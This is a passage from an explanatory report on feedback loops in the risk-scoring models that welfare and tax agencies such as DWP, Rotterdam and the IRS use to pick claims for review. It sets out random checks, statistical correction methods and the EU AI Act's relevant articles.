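A trial of this kind compares the algorithm with the police's usual practice. If usual practice already leads to unequal arrests and the algorithm copies it, the proportions won't change. The trial is therefore evidence that the algorithm doesn't make arrests more unequal, but not that it avoids repeating existing inequality. A small change could also fail to reach statistical significance, and a feedback loop that takes years of retraining to develop might not appear during a trial.

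Evidence from welfare agencies also gives little support for steady growth in unequal scrutiny. DWP's 2024 and 2025 assessments both found disparities by age and nationality in its advances model, which suggests they lasted at least a year. The Swedish data cover only 2017, so they cannot show change from year to year. In Amsterdam, the bias against non-Dutch applicants reversed after the city reweighted its training data, so a single retraining can change which group faces more scrutiny.

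Researchers have also had little chance to observe a loop in many systems. Rotterdam retrained its model every year but kept changing the inputs, and then stopped using the model. DWP retrains only when it detects a problem. The IRS bases its main scoring formula for individual returns on random audits. The lack of evidence that unequal scrutiny grows is therefore weak evidence that it does not, particularly in agencies that keep their models and results secret.

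### What records would settle the question

An agency could measure whether unequal scrutiny grows by keeping each version of its model and running the same set of people through all of them. Since the people would stay the same, any change in the gap between groups would come from the model. Rotterdam could do this with its annual versions if it still has the files and the necessary data. Lighthouse Reports had the file for only one version.

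This test would not show why the gap changed. To find out, the agency could train two versions of each new model, one on all past reviews and another only on reviews of randomly chosen people. If the gap between groups grew only in the version trained on all reviews, the cases selected by the algorithm would be the likely cause. Both versions would need the same inputs and the same number of cases, since otherwise a difference between them might only reflect the amount of data.

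The agency would also need to know how often people in each group actually make mistakes. A growing gap in flags could be justified if mistakes had become more common in the group flagged more often, and a constant gap could hide a growing bias if mistakes had become less common in that group. The agency could estimate these rates by reviewing randomly chosen people and breaking down the results by group and year. It could then calculate what share of people with correct claims it had reviewed in each group and see whether the difference between groups changed.

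With about 500 random reviews from each group, an agency could miss a real difference of up to five percentage points, as with the Swedish data. It could therefore miss a loop that widened the recorded difference by one point a year for several years. It could combine several years of results to get a larger sample, but only if the benefit rules and the way officials conduct reviews had stayed much the same.

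Records of how Rotterdam selected each case would also let it separate the effects of the model's picks from those of its older methods. The IRS could compare the racial gap in tax audits before and after it changed its scoring model in 2024, provided it also accounted for changes in staff and in the number of audits.

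## Whether random checks and statistical correction can break the loop

To find out what its model misses, an agency has to review some of the claims the model did not pick. Reformers therefore ask agencies to do random checks, in which claims are chosen by lot whatever their risk score. Statisticians have also proposed ways to learn more from the reviews agencies already do, but most of these methods rely on assumptions that a strict cut-off breaks. They can help an agency learn more from random checks but seldom replace them.

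### What a random sample can establish

In the running example, officials reviewed 500 of 10,000 claims, found 150 wrong ones and left 9,500 unopened. Suppose they now check 400 of the unopened claims at random and find that 36, or 9%, are wrong. The unopened claims then probably include about 855 wrong ones, and the model's recall is 150 out of 1,005, or about 15%.

Chance affects any sample. If a share p of n randomly chosen claims are wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

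1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which comes to 2.8 percentage points here. The number of missed claims therefore probably lies between about 590 and 1,120, and recall between 12% and 20%. Before the checks, the agency could rule out almost nothing. Recall would have been 100% if all the unopened claims were correct and 1.6% if all were wrong.

The margin of error depends on the number of random checks and hardly at all on the number of claims. A department that reviews a million claims a year could make 1% of those reviews random and get a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. A city that reviews 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, as Rotterdam did with its model, would have to use more than a quarter of its reviews for 400 random checks.

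The draw can give some claims a higher chance of selection than others. In the earlier example of score bands, the unopened claims were 4,500 in a middle band, 14% of them wrong, and 5,000 in a low band, 4% of them wrong. Suppose the agency draws 300 claims from the middle band (one in 15) and 100 from the low band (one in 50), and finds 43 errors in the middle band and 4 in the low one. Each middle-band error represents 15 wrong claims and each low-band error 50, which gives an estimate of 845. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The margin of error is roughly 260 claims either way, about the same as for 400 equal-chance draws, but officials find 47 errors instead of 36. However, the low-band estimate depends on only four errors, and a fifth would add 50 to the total.

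### What random checks cost

An agency with 500 reviews a year can't easily add 400 more. Suppose it instead reserves 50 of the 500 for random checks. At the model's average hit rate, the 50 flagged claims it skips would have included 15 errors. The random checks would find four or five, so the agency would miss at most about 10 of the 150 errors it would otherwise have found. It would miss fewer if it skipped the lowest-scoring flagged claims.

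However, 50 checks give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If about 9% of the checked claims are wrong, the agency can conclude only that between 1% and 17% of the unopened claims are wrong, or about 100 to 1,600 claims. Accumulating 400 checks would take eight years, and by then the benefit rules and the model would probably have changed.

Small random samples are even slower at finding particular blind spots. If the model has wrongly stopped selecting a type of claim that makes up 200 of the 9,500, the agency will check about one such claim a year. It would take 19 years to check 20 of them, the number of reviews that led the model to stop selecting them.

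Retraining on so few cases is also risky. Each of the 50 random checks stands for 190 unopened claims, so once the cases are properly weighted, four or five errors found among them would count for more in the new model than all the errors among the flagged claims. One unusual case could change whom the model picks.

### Equal care with random and flagged claims

The estimate is accurate only if officials review random claims as carefully as flagged ones. Suppose they expect to find nothing in the random claims and catch only half the errors there. They would find 18 errors instead of 36, and the model's recall would seem to be 26% instead of 15%. If they reviewed the random claims more carefully than the flagged ones, the model would look worse than it is.

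The usual safeguard is not to tell officials which claims were selected at random, as DWP does for advance requests. To also meet the Dutch data protection authority's condition that officials understand the selection, an agency could perhaps have them record their findings first, then show them why the claim was flagged before any decision takes effect.

According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, IRS examiners go through a randomly chosen return almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits concentrate on specific issues. The hit rates from the two kinds of audit therefore aren't comparable.

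### Random audits of US tax returns

The IRS conducts its random audits through the National Research Program. The program divides taxpayers into classes by income and by the tax credits they claim, draws returns at random within each class, and weights the results so that they represent all taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* reports that the sample was about 15,000 returns a year and shrinking. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

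Such samples exist partly because the law requires federal agencies to estimate their improper payments. Guidelines from 2018 called for a margin of error of 3 points or less, which the 400 checks in the example would barely meet. Later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

Random audits are slow to produce results. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for tax years 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). It first had to choose the returns, finish the audits and validate the data. A benefits agency whose rules change every year would need its results much sooner.

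The IRS has been testing artificial intelligence to choose returns for the random programme, hoping to find more noncompliance with the same number of audits. This is statistically sound as long as every return keeps a known chance of selection and the IRS weights the results accordingly. But it makes the sample, which serves as a check on models, depend on a model. GAO recorded in its follow-up that by August 2025 the IRS had documented how it built the models and set risk levels. In May 2025, however, officials had said that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

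Staff cuts make it harder for the IRS to spare examiners for random audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that auditing and collections staff had fallen to 17,517 by January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024.

### Looking for unpaid tax and estimating it at the same time

The IRS runs its random audits separately from the audits it uses to collect tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, uses a model to predict the unpaid tax on each return. The agency can first audit a few returns with the highest predictions. It then groups returns with similar predictions into bins, draws a bin at random, and audits a random return from that bin. Bins with higher predictions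 are more likely to be drawn. The agency repeats the draws until it runs out of audits.

One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions, from close to an ordinary random sample to close to picking only the returns with the highest predictions. Every return still has a known chance of selection, so the agency can weight the results to get an estimate of total unpaid tax that is right on average.

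Henderson and colleagues simulated the method on random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year the model could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the audit results a year later. In the first two years it selected returns at random. The table shows the results over 20 runs.

| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
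|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, setting 1 | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, setting 2 | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Always auditing the highest predictions gave an estimate about 16% off. The error varied little between runs, so repeating the exercise would not have exposed it. Adding a 10% random sample cut the error to about 6%. Adaptive bin sampling nearly eliminated the average error, but its estimate for any one year could easily be wrong by 25% or more. An agency that has to publish a reliable figure every year might prefer a small, consistent bias, although Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes.

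Auditing only the highest predictions also recovered the most tax, though its lead over the mixed methods could have been due to chance. So not exploring didn't reduce revenue in this test. The test conditions favoured this approach because the returns came from a random sample that changed every year, which gave the model varied cases even without exploration. Henderson and colleagues warn that this variation might not be enough in a larger population. They also left out any effect of audits on tax evasion.

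### Deciding when to stop reviewing a type of claim

A random sample spreads its checks over all unopened claims, but some are much more worth checking than others. Research on exploration studies how long an agency should keep reviewing a type of claim that looks unpromising. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best answer for a simple case, with decisions such as lending in mind. Reviewing a claim in a benefits agency corresponds to granting a loan, because each reveals the outcome.

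Suppose claims of one type arrive one after another, and officials have reviewed n of them and found a share p̂ wrong. A review is worth its cost if the true share is above c. The agency values each later gain slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ below 1. The value of being able to review more of these claims is then

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ × [ p̂ × V(n+1, (n × p̂ + 1) ÷ (n+1)) + (1 − p̂) × V(n+1, n × p̂ ÷ (n+1)) ], 0 }

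The term p̂ − c is the expected gain from the next review. The bracketed part is the value of continuing after that review, which depends on whether the review finds an error. If the sum is below zero, the agency should stop reviewing that type. It then learns nothing more about the type, so it never starts again.

Wei proved that the agency should continue even when p̂ is somewhat below c, because the next reviews may show that the type is better than it looks. The lowest p̂ at which it should continue is furthest below c when n is small, and rises towards c as reviews accumulate.

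Suppose reviewing a type of claim pays if more than 10% of those claims are wrong, and officials have found one error in 20 reviews. If the agency relies only on those 20 reviews, there is still about a 13.5% chance that the true share is above 10%. Fifty more reviews would cost as much as finding five errors is worth, but would find only 2.5 on average. However, there is about a 9% chance that they would find at least seven, which would make the type worth reviewing. Under these assumptions, the 50 reviews pay for themselves if the agency expects more than about 600 further claims of this type. Wei's rule does better than this fixed plan because the agency decides after every review whether to continue.

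Because the rule doesn't involve chance, it may be easier to defend to claimants than a lottery. But it treats people differently depending on when they claim. Wei notes that early applicants for a loan benefit from the lender's leniency. In a benefits agency, the first people with an unfamiliar kind of claim instead face the most reviews.

The proof assumes that the claims are alike, that the share of wrong ones doesn't change, that each review reveals the truth at once, and that there is no fixed annual limit on reviews. Wei found that an agency should never stop reviewing completely if it cares about the average result over an unlimited future, with later gains counting as much as early ones. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) extended the method to claims that differ by running the rule separately for each type, and used a model's predictions where there are too many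 types for that. Neither version estimates how many wrong claims the agency misses, because the agency doesn't check the types it has stopped reviewing. To estimate that number, the agency would still need a random sample.

### Learning from officials who open more files

Some methods try to avoid extra reviews by using existing differences between officials. Suppose an agency distributes claims at random, so that two officials each receive 1,000 similar ones. The first opens 100 claims and finds 30 errors. The second opens 400 and finds 60. The second official's results show that at least 60 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and as many as 660 could be, if every unopened claim is wrong. The first official's results give a wider range, from 30 to 930.

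Both officials received about the same number of wrong claims, so the agency can apply the narrower range to both. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the highest minimum comes from the decision-maker most likely to make the choice that reveals the outcome. If the agency also assumes that at most 15% of unopened claims are wrong, the rate the busier official found among opened claims, the maximum falls from 660 to 150.

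Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences between judges to compare them with a model. An agency could similarly have a model pick 100 of the 400 files that the busier official opened, then compare the hit rate for those 100 with the other official's. But this tests the busier official's screening and the model's ranking together, because the model can't pick from the 600 files that official left unopened.

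These methods assume that the agency distributes claims at random and that officials differ only in how many files they open. The wide differences between Chicago's groups of inspectors suggest that officials may also differ a great deal in what they find. The methods also don't work if a computer applies the same cut-off to everyone. An agency could create variation by randomly assigning claims to teams with higher and lower cut-offs. It would then learn about claims just below the usual cut-off, but not about the lowest-scoring ones.

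### Treating officials' agreement as an answer

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues fill in missing outcomes with officials' judgements. They first train a model to predict what officials decided in past cases, then measure how much each official's decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction draws on the decisions of many officials, they infer that officials agree about that kind of case. They use the officials' decision as the label for those cases and the recorded outcome for all others.

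De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Existing models predict placement outside the home, but a child can be at risk without needing placement. The researchers found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but the placement label missed, and their method identified such cases more precisely.

Under this method, a benefits agency's model would treat a certain kind of claim as correct if caseworkers almost always passed over it. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that caseworkers may agree because they share mistakes or prejudices, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. They suggest checking whether the combined labels treat demographic groups differently, but say the result would not be conclusive. The method also relies on officials' past judgements, so it can't be used where a computer has always selected the cases.

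### Estimating without the missing outcomes

Other methods start with the model's own predictions. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens correct for hospital records that count untested patients as healthy. Their method gives each untested patient a provisional probability of illness, trains a new model on these and the real test results, and uses that model to update the probabilities, repeating until the probabilities settle. It also uses an estimate of how likely each patient was to be tested, so that patients from a group don't seem sicker just because the group is tested more often. In simulations and on a sepsis task built from real patient records, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without making the overall ranking of patients worse.

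The method assumes that group membership affects who gets tested, but doesn't affect who is ill once the other information about a patient is taken into account. It also assumes that tests are always accurate. Chang and Wiens concede that it can't provide any information about patients who have no chance of being tested. Every claim below a fixed cut-off likewise has no chance of being reviewed.

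A more cautious approach is to draw only conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. In a preliminary draft of October 2026, Liu and colleagues ask whether an alternative to the current algorithm could be more accurate for two groups without widening the gap in how often it selects them. In some cases they can construct an alternative that does better for every possible set of missing outcomes.

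This is possible because an agency already knows the results of the flags it might drop, so it needs no information about claims that nobody has reviewed. Suppose that one kind of claim makes up 100 of the 400 flagged claims in Group A and 20 of the 100 in Group B, and that reviewers found five of these claims wrong in Group A and one in Group B. If the model stops flagging this kind of claim, the agency avoids 95 unnecessary reviews in Group A and 19 in Group B but misses six wrong claims. The difference in flags between the groups falls from 300 to 220.

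However, this part of the paper uses an accuracy measure that suits agencies badly because it weights unnecessary reviews and missed errors equally. On that measure, accuracy improves when an agency stops reviewing any type of claim with a hit rate below 50%. An agency whose flags are right 30% of the time could end up reviewing almost nobody. It would need a measure that gives more weight to missed errors.

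Liu and colleagues also give exact estimates for any measure of accuracy, but these need two further assumptions. The file must contain everything that affects both whether a claim gets a review and whether it is wrong, and every kind of claim must have a real chance of review. Random checks make both assumptions true by design. The paper doesn't yet apply these methods to real data.

### People who are under no suspicion

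The most obvious objection to random checks is that they burden people whom nobody suspects. In the sample of 400, officials would have reviewed 364 correct claims. In the IRS simulation, 53% of random audits found almost nothing, compared with about 38% of audits under the mixed methods. Random checks also can't be gentler than ordinary reviews, or comparing the two would be unfair.

Reserving part of the existing reviews adds less to this burden than the total suggests. The 50 random checks include about 45 correct claims, while the 50 flagged claims they replace would have included about 35, so about ten more people with correct claims would go through a review each year, out of 10,000 claimants. Every unflagged claimant also has the same chance of a random check, about one in 190, whereas a model's mistakes may fall on the same groups every year. An agency could temporarily exempt people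 it has recently checked, or pay people for their time if their claims prove correct. Sarah Lawsky's 2008 law article on random tax audits is about compensating audited taxpayers.

Some agencies can avoid the extra burden. DWP already checks thousands of randomly chosen benefit claims each year for its fraud statistics. It could run the model it is testing for Targeted Case Review on the Universal Credit claims in that sample and count how many of the errors the model flags. That would estimate the model's recall without new reviews, provided that the staff who check the sample look for the same errors as reviewers do.

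### Errors that reviews don't find

Random checks also can't correct for officials catching a larger share of the errors in one group than in another. If that happens, as in the earlier example, the recorded error rates will stay unequal even when the agency chooses every claim at random. Weighting doesn't help, because the results are inaccurate even for the claims officials reviewed. Random checks therefore address the loops caused by counting the errors found or by giving up on a type of claim too early, but not the loop caused by unequal searching.

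Double reviews can help an agency estimate how many errors its officials miss. Suppose two officials separately review the same 1,000 random claims. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second official found half of the first one's errors. If the second also found half of all errors, the total is about 100. An agency could repeat this for each group to see whether officials miss more errors in one than in another. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because both officials will miss them. Double reviews also leave the agency with fewer reviews for other claims.

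The IRS statistically adjusts its estimates for what examiners miss, based on differences in their skill and experience. GAO reports that this raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the adjusted estimate is therefore errors that no examiner found, even in audits that go through returns nearly line by line. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying the causes. In July 2025 the IRS said it was working with an outside group on a new method, which it planned to use for estimates due in summer 2026.

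### Whether agencies should score claimants at all

Some campaigners want agencies to stop giving claimants risk scores. They object that a score treats a person as suspect because of what other people with similar characteristics did, and better statistics don't resolve that objection. If parents on low incomes do make more mistakes, an accurate model will select more of them for review, and most of those reviews will find nothing. Campaigners can also argue that the agency could prevent many of these mistakes, for example by simplifying rules or using data from employers, as Sweden now does for parental benefit.

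Ending scoring burdens claimants too. If the agency in the running example picked claims at random, it would have to review 1,500 of them to find the 150 errors it finds in 500 reviews using the model. Officials would then check 1,350 correct claims instead of 350. With only 500 random reviews, they would find 50 errors and check 450 correct claims.

The case for scoring therefore depends on how much better the model does than chance. A model with a hit rate three times the base rate spares many people a pointless review. Rotterdam's model was apparently about 1.5 times as accurate as random selection, and Amsterdam's pilot did no better than staff. For models like these, the gain may not justify the intrusion, particularly if the agency can't show that its selection is fair. Without random checks, an agency can't tell how much better than chance its model is. The checks can't settle whether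 scoring people by their characteristics is wrong in itself, and someone who thinks it is will want it to end whatever they show.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with feedback loops directly, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

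Human oversight of this kind does little about missed claims, because there is no flag for an official to override. Article 15(4) may also not apply to many agencies, which, like Rotterdam, rebuild their models from time to time rather than use models that update themselves. These agencies would have to rely on Article 10, which requires developers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. The Act doesn't prescribe random checks, but an agency without any would find it hard to show that it had properly looked for a loop.

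It is unclear whether the high-risk class includes models that select claims for review. The Act's list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that estimates whether a claim is wrong comes close to evaluating eligibility. An agency could reply that the official does the evaluating and the model only sorts claims, as agencies argue about Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, but not if they profile people, and many selection rules count as profiling under the Dutch data protection authority's broad definition. The list's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring, so it doesn't cover welfare agencies.

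Models that select tax returns are probably outside the high-risk class. The list has no entry for tax assessment, and under the Act's preamble, systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

The EU has postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a welfare agency that retrains a model on its own selections has no duty under these articles to look for a feedback loop.
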